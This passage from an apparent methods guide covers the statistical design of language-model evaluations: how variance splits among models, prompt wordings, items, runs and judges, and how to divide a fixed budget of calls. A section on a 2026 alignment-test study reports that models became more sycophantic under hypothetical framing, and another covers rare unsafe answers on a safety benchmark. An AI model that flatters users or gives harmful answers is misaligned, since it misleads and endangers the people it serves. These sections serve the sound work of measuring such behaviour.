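|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9 | 69 | 51.3 |
| Prompt | 36.4 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1 | 3 | 10.8 |
| Runs | 10.6 | 16 | 33.7 |

Across all ten prompts, the prompt mattered almost as much for originality as the model. Most of the prompt's effect comes from prompts that use a different strategy, such as a persona or a warning against generic ideas. Among the four plain requests, the prompt's share falls to about 12 per cent, even though two of them add hints about originality.

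The variance of the interaction shrinks even more, to about an eighth as much among the plain requests as among all ten prompts. The persona prompt alone produces about half of the interaction in the full study. GPT 5.1 led Grok 4.1 by 0.07 to 0.22 points under all four plain requests but trailed it under the persona prompt. So for this task, ordinary rewording seems unlikely to reverse differences between models unless they are small.

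Grok ranked first under the persona prompt and eleventh under the prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking, which is why a ranking over mixed prompts needs care. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second under every prompt, so its high ranking doesn't depend on which of the ten prompts a team chooses.

A prompt can have a large effect even when prompts explain a small share of the variance. Prompts account for only 4.2 per cent of the variance in fluency, the number of ideas per answer. Haase and colleagues call this share negligible, yet the persona prompt reduced the average number of ideas from 58 to 20. The share is small because fluency varies so much between models and runs. Mistral Nemo averaged 11 ideas per answer and GPT 5.2 averaged 158. A team should therefore report effects in the original units as well as shares of variance. The drop in fluency also affects how to interpret originality,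 since the persona prompt's higher average originality comes from a much shorter list.

The researchers calculated the narrow reported intervals, such as 35.8 to 37.1 per cent for the prompts' share of originality, by resampling the runs while keeping the same models and prompts. The intervals therefore show how much the share might change if someone repeated the same study, but give little indication of how much it might change with ten new prompts. By the usual formula for a variance estimated from ten values, the true variance between prompts could be anywhere from about half to more than three times the estimate.

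Because the study used only one object, it also cannot show whether the results would hold for others. Haase and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of object had little effect on creativity scores, but the ranking of models could still depend on it. The study's automated scorer tended to give longer ideas higher scores. After Haase and colleagues adjusted for length, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first and the reasoning version of Qwen rose from sixth to third.

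How much the choice of model affects results relative to the choice of prompt varies by task. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) crossed 58 prompts with six models on a scoring task, and the model usually mattered more than the prompt. One exception was Magistral, whose scores agreed with the reference scores much better under four of the prompts than under the rest.

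### Testing a claim about content

The same design works for claims about the content of models' writing as well as its quality. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open-weight models 36 short openings with no topic to continue. The openings came in six styles, including conversational ("Actually,") and expository ("This article presents,"). Each model produced 16,000 texts, and another language model labelled the topics.

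The four model families wrote about different subjects. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, compared with about a fifth for DeepSeek and Qwen. Llama wrote the least technical text and the most literature.

To test whether these results depended on the choice of openings, the researchers randomly split them into two halves, each with three openings per style. They compared the topics from the two halves using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The divergence averaged only 0.064 over ten random splits, so the results hardly depended on which openings of a given style they used.

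The style of the opening affected the topics. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational, step-by-step and punctuation-only openings, while expository openings led to more text about medicine and biology. Splitting the openings at random could not reveal this effect because both halves contained the same mixture of styles. The finding that GPT-OSS writes mostly about programming and mathematics therefore applies to this mixture, and a study with more expository openings might get a different percentage.

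The narrower claim that GPT-OSS writes more technical text than Llama could still hold in every style. To test it, a team could calculate the percentage of technical texts for each combination of model family and style, then compare the two families within each style.

In the same study, the divergence between the two GPT-OSS models was about 0.06, no larger than the 0.075 between the two halves of the openings for the GPT-OSS family. The second GPT-OSS model therefore adds little evidence that a claim about topics holds across models.

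All these results come from models run without their chat template, the hidden formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. When Kwon and Zou used the template, the models often replied to an opening by asking what the user wanted. In a separate test, they asked 14 models to write a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver when the template was on, but the metaphors were much more varied without it. The findings about favourite topics therefore describe how these models continue raw text, and separate tests would be needed to show what they write about in ordinary conversations.

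## Dividing a fixed budget among models, wordings, items and runs

In a crossed study, the number of texts to generate is

$$\text{calls} = \text{models} \times \text{wordings} \times \text{items} \times \text{runs}$$

so doubling any one of the four doubles the total. The LMENTRY part of Mizrahi and colleagues' study, with 16 models, ten tasks, about 240 wordings and 100 items, comes to about 3.8 million calls, even with a single run each.

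Calls also differ in price. Some models cost far more than others, and an LLM judge adds at least one further call per text. The wording of a prompt affects the price because providers charge by the length of the text. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) had models label social media posts, film reviews and news headlines. Adding definitions of the categories made their prompts 92 per cent longer, while concise versions were 54 per cent shorter.

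### What researchers leave out

Mizrahi and colleagues left closed commercial models out of their main test, partly because running all of it on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars. To limit costs, they also used only 100 items per wording and tested the OpenAI models only on a small scale.

Atreja and colleagues kept all their items and tested fewer models. They crossed up to 16 prompts with three models on four datasets, which produced 362,928 labels, and excluded Claude and GPT-4 because they were too expensive for a design of that size. Leaving models out matters because the same prompt change often affected the three tested models differently. Adding a definition of toxicity raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 69 to 73 per cent but lowered Falcon 7B's from 31 to 24 per cent, so these results can't be used to predict how the definition would affect GPT-4.

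Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation*, limited costs by repeating the whole process on only 10 of their 50 scientific papers. Models wrote a related-work section for each paper and revised it over five rounds. In every round, an LLM judge checked each citation three times. With an average of 13.5 cited papers, four models and three versions of the experiment, one run on all 50 papers takes about 120,000 citation checks. The researchers warn that such a design can easily reach a five-figure cost.

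Their data give some support to that choice. Scores from LLM judges changed little between runs, while several scores varied widely from paper to paper. Whether a section had the right length varied more between runs.

Leaving out a model narrows the claim a study can make, whereas using fewer wordings, items or runs makes the comparison less precise by an amount the team can calculate.

### The error in a difference between two models

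The calculation starts from the earlier equation for a score, with terms added for the item *i*:

$$Y_{mpir} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + \delta_i + (\beta\delta)_{pi} + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + (\alpha\delta)_{mi} + (\alpha\beta\delta)_{mpi} + \epsilon_{mpir}$$

Here δ is the general difficulty of the item, and (βδ) allows an item to be harder under one wording than another. If models A and B answer the same items under the same wordings, then δ and (βδ) drop out of the difference between their scores, just as β did before. What remains is the true difference between the models and four sources of error. We can write their variances as follows:

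- *MP* is the variance of the interaction between model and prompt wording.
- *MI* is the variance of the interaction between model and item, since some documents or questions suit one model better than another.
- *MPI* is the variance that belongs to a particular model on a particular item under a particular wording.
- *E* is run noise, the variance between repeated runs of an identical prompt.

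Averaging independent values divides their variance by the number of values. A study with *V* wordings, *N* items and *R* runs averages over *V* values of the first kind of error, *N* of the second, *VN* of the third and *VNR* of the fourth. Both models contribute all four errors, so the total is doubled:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B) = 2\left[\frac{MP}{V} + \frac{MI}{N} + \frac{MPI}{VN} + \frac{E}{VNR}\right]$$

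The standard error is the square root of this. The formula assumes that both models are equally variable and that the team wants to generalise to other wordings and items of the same kind. If A and B answered different items, differences in item difficulty would also add to the error.

Suppose a team scores summaries from 0 to 100 and knows that MP is 9, MI is 400, MPI is 100 and E is 300. These invented figures correspond to typical deviations of 3, 20, 10 and 17 points. The team has a budget of 1,200 calls per model. The table shows five ways to divide these calls, with the four terms inside the brackets and the resulting standard error in points.

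| Wordings | Items | Runs | MP term | MI term | MPI term | E term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 9.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1 | 9.00 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 100 | 1 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 1,200, split evenly | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.7 |

Run noise contributes the same 0.25 in every row because *VNR* is the number of calls per model. A call that uses a new item or wording reduces run noise as much as a repeat does, and it also reduces other errors.

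In the last row, each wording gets its own 100 items, so no item appears under two wordings. A and B still receive each item under the same wording, so its difficulty still cancels. A five-point lead is about three standard errors in this design and less than one in the first. Mizrahi and colleagues similarly estimated the OpenAI models' average scores by drawing a random paraphrase for each item and repeating this 20 times.

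The split design's drawbacks are that it needs 1,200 items and measures less precisely how A's lead changes between wordings. With 100 different items per wording, items and run noise alone give the lead under each wording a standard error of 4.0 points. When all wordings share the same 100 items, the MI part is identical under every wording, and the noise that affects comparisons between wordings falls to 2.8 points. A team that wants to show that A leads under each wording separately may therefore prefer the fully crossed design.

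The design in the second row of the table is the most misleading. A team that uses one wording cannot estimate MP, so it would leave that term out and report a standard error of 1.2 instead of 4.4.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra wordings. With 1,200 items split evenly among the wordings, the standard error is 4.4 with one wording, 2.4 with four, 1.7 with twelve and 1.3 with forty. The number of calls stays the same, so the only extra work is writing and checking the wordings.

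### Why runs are usually the cheapest cut

Suppose the team in the first row has to save money. Cutting the runs from 12 to one removes 92 per cent of the calls and raises the standard error from 5.3 to 5.8. Keeping all 12 runs and cutting the items from 100 to eight removes about as many calls but raises the standard error to 12.2.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs add on real tasks. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs each, and scored the programs with LeetCode's own tests. On average, a model's five runs on a problem either all passed or all failed about 80 per cent of the time, so a repeat usually added no new information.

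They derive a limit on what repeats can achieve. If $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs on the same problem and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between problems in the model's chance of success, then going from one run to infinitely many divides the variance of the model's score by

$$1 + \frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}$$

The median value was 1.34. Unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14 per cent for the median model and by 23 per cent for the model with the largest value.

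These figures are for a single model's score. Repeats can help somewhat more when two models are compared on the same problems, because much of the variance between problems is shared difficulty, which cancels in the comparison, while the run noise doesn't. Runs also differ more at higher temperatures. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, while studies that sample many programs per problem usually use 0.6 to 1.0.

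Repeats also make it easy to commit pseudoreplication, which is treating repeated results on the same problem as independent. Five runs of 99 problems give 495 results per prompt, and analyzing them this way made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about other problems.

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) used many of their calls for repeats. They asked eight models to decide loan applications, grade appeals and emergency-room priority according to fixed rules, and added either an emotional story or a neutral text of the same length. The main experiment used nine scenarios with twelve versions each, and ran each version 20 times per model, for a total of 17,280 calls. The emotional story changed the approval rate by an average of −0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.4.

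When the researchers paired responses to the emotional and neutral versions, the decision differed in only 2.9 per cent of pairs, so run noise must have been small. Most of the 20 runs probably repeated a decision the model had already given. The small number of scenarios limited the study more than the number of runs did. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that nine scenarios are too few to rule out differences in the effect between scenarios, and they suggest at least 20. Running 45 scenarios four times each would have taken the same number of calls but more human work, because both researchers checked the correct decision for each scenario.

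### An $80 test with few items

In 2026, a team tested whether rewording prompts changes the results of alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour in a model. They used 14 models and three tests, which covered honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model wrote 26 variations of each prompt, from typos to changes in tone and framing, and language models scored the responses.

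The team ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, for a total of 124 runs per original prompt. The test used two original prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, and produced about 12,000 responses in all. It cost roughly $80, or less than a cent per response, and took about 100 hours of the team's time.

The results were mostly inconclusive. More capable models were not consistently less sensitive to rewording, and larger prompt changes did not consistently have larger effects. Many scores were already close to 0 or 1, so they had little room to move further in that direction. Presenting the situation as hypothetical had the clearest effect, making models more sycophantic, particularly the less capable ones. However, older Llama models accounted for much of that relationship, and a hypothetical framing is arguably a new condition rather than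 a rewording.

The 20 repeats of each original prompt were useful because they showed how much responses vary when the prompt stays the same. On the sycophancy test, responses from almost all the models varied more between variations of the prompt than between repeats, so the wording had some effect, though its direction was unpredictable. The difference was less clear on the other two tests.

The design's weakness, which the team recognised, is its small number of original prompts. With the variances from the worked example, the standard error of the difference between two models would be at least 20 points with two items, however many times each item was run. Four runs per variation are also very few for a yes-or-no score. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the rate measured from four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points.

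The team made 248 calls per model for the honesty test. The same number of calls could have covered 31 original prompts under four wordings, with two runs each. That design would have been much better for estimating how far rewording changes the results in general, but it would have covered only a few of the 26 kinds of change the team wanted to explore.

### When repeats are worth the money

Repeated runs help when a team can't add items and makes no claims about other items. Suppose a study compares models on three particular story premises under four wordings. Differences between the premises are then part of the result, not a source of error, so the MI term drops out. With the variances used above, going from one run to ten lowers the standard error from 8.4 to 5.1 points. The benefit is larger if the output varies a lot from run to run, as stories written at a high temperature often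 do.

Repeats can also pay when new items are expensive. For a single model, Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs as

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

where $c_p$ is the cost of adding a problem and $c_g$ the cost of generating one answer. On their programming problems, repeats begin to pay once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 generations, and five runs are best when it costs about 88. The exact number matters little. If problems turned out to be ten times as expensive as that, five runs would make the interval only 1.3 per cent wider than the best choice would. If they were ten times cheaper, it would be 9 per cent wider. A study of ten models uses each new problem ten times, which makes adding problems more attractive than the formula for one model suggests.

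Finding rare failures takes many more runs. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 1 per cent of the time, five runs have about a 5 per cent chance of catching it, and 150 runs have a 78 per cent chance. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested two small open models on 5,694 requests from a safety benchmark, using both 5 and 150 runs per request.

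| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Requests with at least one unsafe response, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Requests with at least one unsafe response, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Five runs were enough to estimate each model's overall failure rate, and the other 145 would have added almost nothing to a comparison of those rates. But five runs were far too few to find which requests can make a model fail. A team comparing models by the number of such requests needs to give every model the same number of runs, because a model tested more often will appear to fail on more requests.

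Some of the additional failures are probably false alarms. One of the researchers scored 200 responses by hand and found that about a fifth of those the automated judge had called failures were acceptable. Over 150 runs, one mistake by the judge is enough to put a request on the list.

Researchers can find many of these failures without running every request 150 times. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of the first five runs and used it to rank the requests that had not yet failed. The top tenth of that ranking contained 25 per cent of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19 per cent for Gemma, compared with an expected 10 per cent for a random tenth. For Qwen, a simpler ranking by similarity to requests that had already failed did almost as well.

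### Repeat a small part of the study

With one run for each combination of model, wording and item, the team can't separate MPI from run noise. A model may have written a poor summary because that wording doesn't suit it on that document, or because that run went badly. This doesn't affect the current study's standard error, since the formula uses only the sum of MPI and run noise when *R* is 1, but the team can't tell whether more runs would help.

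The remedy is to run a random subsample of prompts a second time. Half the average squared difference between the two scores then estimates E. For example, scores of 70 and 50 differ by 20, so that pair contributes 400/2 = 200. With roughly normal noise, repeating 100 prompts takes 100 extra calls and estimates E to within about 14 per cent (one standard error). Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to measure the sources of error, and that two or three runs are enough to do so.

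Repeated runs measure run noise only if the model generates a new response each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent repeated judge prompts through a service that stored earlier responses, and 99.8 per cent of the repeats initially came back as exact copies, which would have made run noise appear to be zero. Anand noticed because each response carried an identifier, which is a good reason to save identifiers along with the texts.

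### Using a pilot to plan the full study

In a real study, the variances aren't known in advance. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing proposes estimating them from a small pilot and then projecting the error of larger designs, a method from educational testing. The pilot crosses a few levels of everything that could vary, such as items, wordings and judges. Researchers fit a mixed model to the results to estimate each variance, then put the estimates into a formula like the one above. They try different numbers of items, wordings, judges and runs, and choose the design with the smallest error within their budget.

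In Messing's simulations under the standard assumptions, this method identified the most useful single change every time. In a separate test on labelling political texts, a small pilot led to the same general advice as a full run eight times as large.

Messing also tested the method on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, comparing three ways to spend the same number of calls:

- The first used one wording and ran every question three times.
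- The second used one wording and one run, and added questions until it had used all 200.
- The third followed the projection from a pilot of 30 questions. It added the other 170 first and then more wordings.

The first method's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times the third's at every budget. The second did well until it ran out of questions, after which extra money no longer helped. The third kept improving, and at the larger budgets its error was about half the second's. The third's advantage over the second depends on the limit of 200 questions, because a team with more questions could have kept adding them.

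Messing's projections are for a single model's score, so they include the general difficulty of questions and wordings, which cancels when two models are compared. Differences between questions made up about 80 per cent of the variance on MMLU, and much of that would cancel. The advice to add questions first would probably still hold for comparisons, because the interaction between questions and models accounted for another 10.5 per cent, well above the 2.7 per cent for wording mentioned earlier.

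A pilot gives only a rough estimate of MP because it contains few wordings. With two models, eight wordings, 50 shared items, one run and the variances used above, the estimate would average 9, with a standard error of about 9. A low estimate from such a pilot is weak grounds for using a single wording in the full study. Spreading the calls over several wordings is safer and adds no calls.

### When the judge matters more than the wording

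A study with LLM judges also has to decide how many to use. Messing applied the same method to the safety ratings of responses to the AILuminate benchmark, discussed in the previous section. Differences in strictness among the three judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 per cent. Both shares were larger than those from the wording of the judge prompt and from the interaction between wording and judge.

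Extra calls soon bring little further benefit, according to the projections. Compared with one judge and one judge prompt, three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the single-judge, single-prompt design and lower the error by only about another 5 per cent. MLCommons, the organisation behind AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work.

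The largest component, differences in judge strictness, matters less when comparing models, because a judge that is equally strict with both models leaves the gap between their scores unchanged. A judge that is stricter with one model than with the other can change the gap, and Messing's analysis does not measure this interaction between model and judge.

Anand's does. The study covered 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and nine judges who rated every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Its error formula has the same structure as the one for wordings, with judges in their place. If $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance of the interaction between system and judge, and $n_j$ is the number of judges, then the term

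$$\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}$$

remains however many items the team adds. On items from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, two systems had to differ by 0.63 points for one judge to separate them reliably with 30 items. With the benchmark's full 80 items, the threshold fell only to 0.54. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale, and all 17 were below the threshold.

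That comparison is probably somewhat too harsh, because the nine judges included an outdated model and one that Anand had chosen for being weak. With 30 MT-Bench items, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 25 judges like those in the full panel, but only five like the six current models. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80 per cent of the variance in average scores reflects real differences between systems. For items from two other public benchmarks, one current judge was enough in one case and three in the other.

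Improving the judging method can be more efficient than adding judges. When Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 rating with MT-Bench's own judge prompt, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed on matched material fell from 18 to three. Asking judges which of two responses was better reduced it to one. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Judging both orders doubles the number of calls but still requires fewer than using three judges. The test of pairwise judging covered only 12 systems, and its estimates are less precise than the others.

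### Finding the best wording takes more items

Spreading a few items over many wordings works well for estimating an average difference, but poorly for choosing the single best wording. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 prompts on three small open models, using random sets of 50, 100 or 200 items from GSM8K and MMLU. They drew five sets of each size and compared the resulting prompt rankings.

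When prompts were ranked on two different sets of 200 items, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.60 to 0.91, depending on the model and task. But the same prompt came first in both rankings at most 30 per cent of the time, and only 20 per cent of the time for Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, where the correlation was 0.91. The leading prompts probably performed almost equally well, so a few items could decide which came first. If so, the choice among them matters little for performance. But a paper's claim that one of them is the best wording will often not replicate.

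Du and colleagues suggest preferring prompts with steady scores. Their rule subtracts a penalty for variation from each prompt's average over *K* sets of items:

$$\mathrm{LCB}_i = \bar{s}_i - z\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_i$ is the prompt's average score, $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation between sets, and *z* the strength of the penalty, which they set to 1. They chose a prompt using four of the sets and tested it on the fifth. The rule did better than choosing the highest average in six of the 18 combinations of model, task and number of items, worse in four and the same in eight. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with 50 items, where accuracy rose from 23 to 31 per cent. This is weak evidence for the rule, since a standard deviation from four sets is very uncertain.

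A more direct solution is to use most of the calls on wordings that could still turn out to be the best. To find the best wording for each OpenAI model, Mizrahi and colleagues tried every wording on ten items, the best 100 on another ten, and the best ten on all the remaining items. For a task with 175 wordings and 100 items, this takes 3,550 calls instead of 17,500. With only ten items in the first round, a good wording may be dropped, so the method finds a wording close to the best more reliably than it finds the best one.

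## Estimating performance over many prompts from few calls

Running every combination of 200 wordings and 100 items takes 20,000 calls per model. Several methods get useful estimates from a small fraction of these combinations, or use fewer calls to score the texts. They estimate different things, so the choice of method depends on the claim being tested.

| Method | What it estimates | Works for graded text? |
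|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Each model's average over the wordings, or the average gap between two models | Yes |
| Narrowing search | The best wording for one model | Yes |
| Predicting missing results | The spread of one model's scores over many wordings | Mainly after conversion to pass or fail |
| Resampling until the average settles | Each model's average, and how many prompts it takes to measure it | Yes |
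| Adaptive judging | The score of each text | Yes |

None of them directly tests whether one model leads another under every wording.

### Drawing a wording for each item

The simplest method uses each item once. The team shuffles its wordings, assigns one to each item, and gives every model the same pairs of item and wording. It then subtracts model B's score from model A's on each pair and averages the differences. If the pool of wordings is large, the standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of items. This standard error includes variation between both items and wordings, because each item has a new wording. With only three or four wordings, it doesn't account for how the results would vary with wordings outside the set.

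With the variances from the previous section's invented example, the difference between two models has a standard error of 5.8 points when all 100 items use the same wording. Giving each item its own wording lowers the standard error to 4.0 points with the same number of calls.

Mizrahi and colleagues repeated the draw 20 times when they estimated the OpenAI models' averages this way. They chose that number using data from their 16 open models. Repeating the draw reduces the influence of chance pairings but adds no items. In the invented example, 20 draws on the same 100 items lower the standard error from 4.0 to 2.9, while a single draw on 500 items would lower it to 1.8 with a quarter of the calls. As with repeated runs, repeating the draw makes sense mainly when the team has no more items.

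A benchmark's own wording can be unrepresentative. In 72.5 per cent of the combinations of model and task, the model scored higher with the original instructions than its estimated average over the paraphrases. For davinci, the oldest of the four models, the original instructions raised the score by 21 points on average.

Random assignment works with any score, including a judge's rating of a story. It fails if each model gets its own random pairs of wordings and items, because a model can then score higher just by getting easier wordings. It also provides almost no information about any single wording, which may have been paired with only one or two items.

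*Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaging over several prompt templates gave a considerably more stable ranking in experiments that left out one template at a time. The paper tested diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. The order under an individual template can still differ from the average order.

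### Narrowing the search for the best wording

The search described in the previous section cuts the number of wordings first to 100 and then to ten. The second cut is riskier because it keeps only a tenth of the remaining wordings after testing each on at most 20 items. With 20 items, a measured accuracy near 80 per cent has a standard error of about nine points, so a wording that is truly five points better than the others can easily miss the final ten.

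For text-davinci-002, the search found wordings that scored above 90 per cent on eight of the ten LMENTRY tasks. Across the four OpenAI models, the best wording found differed significantly in score from the original instructions in 26 of 40 comparisons. That count is probably too high, because Mizrahi and colleagues used the same items to choose the best wording and to measure its score. They advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new samples. The same search also works for graded text.

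### Predicting the results nobody ran

Suppose a team wants to know how a model does under its worst prompt wordings as well as on average. If the team spreads 200 calls evenly over 100 wordings, each wording gets two items, so every measured accuracy is 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The wordings would appear to differ widely even if they were all equally good.

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, address this problem with a method called PromptEval. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students who answered different questions. Here the wordings take the place of the students. For one language model, the probability of a correct answer to item *i* under wording *p* is

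$$\Pr(Y_{pi}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_p$ is how well the wording works and $b_i$ is how hard the item is. If the two are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. Raising θ by 1 increases it to 73 per cent, while an item that the model already answers correctly 90 per cent of the time rises to 96 per cent.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of wording and item so that every wording gets about the same number of items and every item about the same number of wordings.
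2. Run those pairs and fit the formula to the results, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.
3. Use the formula to predict the result for every pair that nobody ran.
4. Calculate each wording's accuracy from the observed and predicted results together, then read off the median, the 5th percentile or any other percentile.

In the third and fourth steps, the estimated accuracy of wording *p* over *J* items is

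$$\hat{S}_p = \frac{1}{J}\left[\sum_{\text{observed } i} Y_{pi} + \sum_{\text{unobserved } i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat\theta_p-\hat b_i)}}\right]$$

If a wording happened to meet only hard items, the second sum corrects for that.

The formula assumes that a better wording helps on every item, but in the study by Meincke and colleagues, the same rewording helped on some questions and hurt on others. PromptEval's average can still be accurate if such effects cancel out, as they did in that study. It will be wrong if, for example, a wording works badly on long documents and the sample happened to pair it with short ones. The estimates are mathematically guaranteed to approach the true values only if the formula is correct. However, PromptEval is fitted to each language model separately, so it doesn't assume that a wording suits all models equally.

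With very few calls, there is too little data to estimate even one θ per wording. The better versions of PromptEval therefore predict each wording's θ from its text, using either a numerical summary of its meaning or features such as the number of colons and line breaks. This can fail when tiny edits matter. In the data from Mizrahi and colleagues, replacing a final full stop with a colon raised one model's accuracy from 4 to 65 per cent. The two prompts would have nearly identical summaries of meaning, so predictions based on those summaries would also be nearly identical.

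Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks, including MMLU, with 100 templates and 15 open models. Running one template on all of MMLU takes about 14,000 calls, and running all 100 takes 1.4 million. With budgets of one to four single-template runs, they estimated the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Average errors were as high as about eight percentage points, depending on the percentile and budget. They conclude that two to four runs are enough for accurate estimates.

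That conclusion is safer for the median than for the extremes, which the paper also found harder to estimate. For most models, the gap between the best and worst template was around ten points within an MMLU subject, so an error of several points at the 5th percentile would be large relative to the gap the team wants to measure. PromptEval's advantage over plain averaging also shrank when the researchers kept only a fifth of the templates, so a team with a dozen wordings has little reason to use it.

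The formula predicts only right or wrong, so scores for graded text must first be converted to one or the other. The paper suggests picking a cut-off so that the share of texts above it matches the average score. If stories average 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cut-off is the score that 62 per cent of them reach. This loses the difference between an adequate story and an excellent one, which may be where two strong models differ. A formula for continuous scores would avoid the loss, but the experiments used the binary one.

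PromptEval can also help find the best wording. After each round, the team drops the wordings with the lowest predicted scores and spends its remaining calls on the others. On all three benchmarks, this approach found wordings closer to the best one than an earlier elimination method that used the same kinds of features.

### Choosing how many prompts to run

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, start from the precision a team wants and work out how many prompts it needs. They treat the prompts that preserve a task's meaning as a population and estimate its mean and variance from a random sample, which statisticians call the method of moments. An evaluation is reliable if

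$$\Pr\left(|\hat\mu - \mu| > \epsilon\right) < \delta$$

where μ is the true mean or variance over all such prompts and $\hat\mu$ is the estimate from the sample. The researchers set ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.1, so an average accuracy must be within one percentage point of the truth with at least 90 per cent probability.

To find the number of prompts needed, they run one reference model under 100 random prompts and treat its average score as the true value. They then average the scores over smaller subsets of those prompts and find the smallest subset size at which 95 per cent of the subset averages fall within one point of the full average, a criterion slightly stricter than the definition. They run every other model on a random sample of that many prompts.

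The team varied the instructions, the layout, and the order of answer options on GPQA Diamond and MMLU. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it varied the instructions, the worked examples, and the test questions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across prompts in brackets.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 (3.0) | 47 (1.7) | 85 (under 1) |
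| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 (3.2) | 27 (1.0) | 79 (1.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 (7.1) | 37 (1.4) | 75 (5.6) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 (2.0) | 37 (7.0) | 86 (under 1) |
| Grok 3 | 47 (1.7) | 43 (1.4) | 86 (1.0) |

These models are now old, but the table shows that the number of prompts needed depends on the model. By the usual normal approximation, estimating the average to within one point 95 per cent of the time takes about 40 prompts for Llama on GPQA and about 200 for DeepSeek. A team that chose its number of prompts based on Llama would therefore measure DeepSeek much less precisely than it intended.

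The subset method can also underestimate how many prompts are needed. Any subset nearly as large as the full set of 100 prompts will agree with it because it contains most of the same prompts. For a model with DeepSeek's spread, the procedure would return about 66 prompts instead of 200. If the number returned is a large fraction of the prompts in the reference run, the team should extend that run.

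Some of the spread in the table comes from chance rather than from the prompts. On SimpleQA, each resampling used a new random 1,000 of roughly 4,000 questions. Drawing different questions alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points, about as much as four of the five models show. Only Claude's 7.0 points are clearly too large to explain this way. On GPQA, which has 198 questions, the standard deviation would be about 3.5 points even if each answer were right or wrong at random from one prompt to the next. GPT-4o's 3.0 points are therefore weak evidence that some prompts are better than others.

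The recipe is less useful for estimating the variance across prompts. A tolerance of 0.01 is strict for an average, but the largest variance in the table is only 0.0051, so an estimate of zero would pass the test for every model. A team that wants to report how much wording matters needs a tolerance set relative to the size of the variance.

The recipe makes no assumption about the scores, so it works for graded text. Its main cost is the reference run. Inference cost $420 for Llama 3.3 70B and $60 to $100 for each of the other four models. Lior and colleagues found that the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper limit on the number of prompts that Llama 3.3 70B needed, so a cheaper model from the same family may be enough for the reference run.

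To compare two models, the team should apply the recipe to the difference between their scores under the same prompts. If each model's average is estimated separately and is off by up to one point, the difference can be off by as much as two.

### Rewording questions about literature and language

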